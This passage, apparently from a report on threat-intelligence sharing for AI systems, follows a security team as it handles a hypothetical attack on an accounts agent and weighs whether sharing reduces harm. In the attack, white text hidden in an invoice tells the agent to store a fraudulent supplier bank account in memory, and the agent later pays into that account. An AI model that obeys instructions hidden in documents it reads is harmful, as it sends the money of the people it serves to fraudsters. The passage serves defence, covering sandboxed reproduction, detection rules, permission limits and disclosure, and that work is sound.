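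### Following one report through a security team

Suppose a wholesaler reports an attack to its industry group. An invoice contained white text instructing an AI agent to save a new bank account for a supplier in its memory, and four days later the agent paid $18,000 into that account. The report gives the invoice sender's address, the account number, the model and a description of the hidden text.

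The security team at the company with the accounts agent can use some of this immediately. It searches recent mail for the sender and searches the payment system for the account number. This takes minutes and requires no knowledge of language models. If the team finds a payment, it calls the bank first.

Next it works out whether the attack could succeed against its own agent. The agent reads invoices from strangers, the program that extracts text from the invoices includes white text, and the agent can write to its memory. If any of these were false, the team could file the report without doing anything further. The team's model differs from the one in the report, but that is a weak reason to ignore the warning, since Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over between model families.

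The team then reproduces the attack on a separate copy of the agent, with invented suppliers, an email server that delivers nothing, a simulated payment system and passwords that work nowhere else. Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS* recommends a limited scope, prior approval, full logging and a way to undo the changes. Being able to undo the changes is particularly important because a successful test leaves a false note in the copy's memory, which could affect every later run.

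One run is weak evidence because an attack may succeed only some of the time. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if the team runs the attack 200 times and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%. The team should also vary the attack's wording, because the fraudster will vary it too.

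MITRE has begun to supply ready-made tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks, scripts that automatically carry out prompt injection attacks on a company's chatbot. The user can choose which model to test. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its free program for imitating attackers. Caldera already has two add-ons for ATLAS techniques, according to Rubinlake. A chatbot test won't show whether the accounts agent would change a supplier's bank details, so the team would have to add invoices, memory and payments itself.

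Suppose the attack works in 12 of the 200 runs. The team writes a rule that flags any invoice with invisible text and tries it on 20,000 old invoices, most of which are presumably honest. It flags 240, because some suppliers' software leaves white text in its templates. The team then requires the hidden text to mention a payment or an account, and the number falls to six. At 900 invoices a week, that is about one false alarm a month, which a clerk can easily check. These figures are invented, but any company with an archive of invoices can run the same test, and the result will be more informative than a supplier's claimed false-positive rate.

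The team labels the rule with its ATLAS technique so that colleagues can see what it is for, but the label doesn't show how well the rule works. In a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, MITRE found that a company can appear to cover most of a group's techniques and still have large gaps in detecting them. A manager's chart would be misleading in the same way if it marked prompt injection as "covered" because of one rule about white text.

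Changing the agent's permissions will probably give more protection than the rule, since it doesn't depend on how the attacker hides the text. The team stops the agent from taking bank details from its memory and has a clerk confirm every new account number by telephone. To justify these changes to auditors, the team can use SAFE-AI, a MITRE project that links ATLAS threats to NIST's standard list of security controls (*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, 2026).

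Then the team reports back to the group. It names the model and its version, describes how the agent reads invoices, and reports 12 successes in 200 attempts. It includes the detection rule and the number of false alarms, but sends the exact wording only to the model's developer. Security teams often mark such messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes that limit how far recipients may share them. A report marked amber, for example, may be shared only within the recipient's organisation and with its clients.

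Three months later the developer updates the model, and the team runs the 200 tests again. If none succeeds, the attack has probably become less effective, but the team should keep the rule and the clerk's check, since a success rate of up to 1.5% is still possible and a reworded attack might do better. The team should also rerun a set of legitimate invoices, because the updated model may refuse to process some of them, and without this test the suppliers would notice before the security team did.

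### Has sharing reduced harm?

No published study seems to compare losses from attacks on AI between organisations that received shared intelligence and those that didn't. Individual cases show that sharing can work. Hugging Face quickly removed the two malicious models that ReversingLabs reported, and companies that blocked the fake Checkmarx domain in time were safer from the LiteLLM malware. But nobody has counted how many companies blocked the domain, or how many would otherwise have loaded the two models.

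Ordinary threat intelligence gives reason for caution. In 2020, Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial suppliers. For 22 attacker groups that both suppliers claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators overlapped on average. Each supplier was evidently missing a great deal, even though ordinary threat intelligence has had much more practice and has more stable indicators than threat intelligence for AI systems.

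A sharing group could produce better evidence with little effort. Each member would record each time a shared rule or account number stopped something it hadn't already found itself, then replay the stopped item on an isolated copy of the agent with that defence switched off. The number of replays that ended in a payment would be a rough count of the frauds that sharing had prevented.
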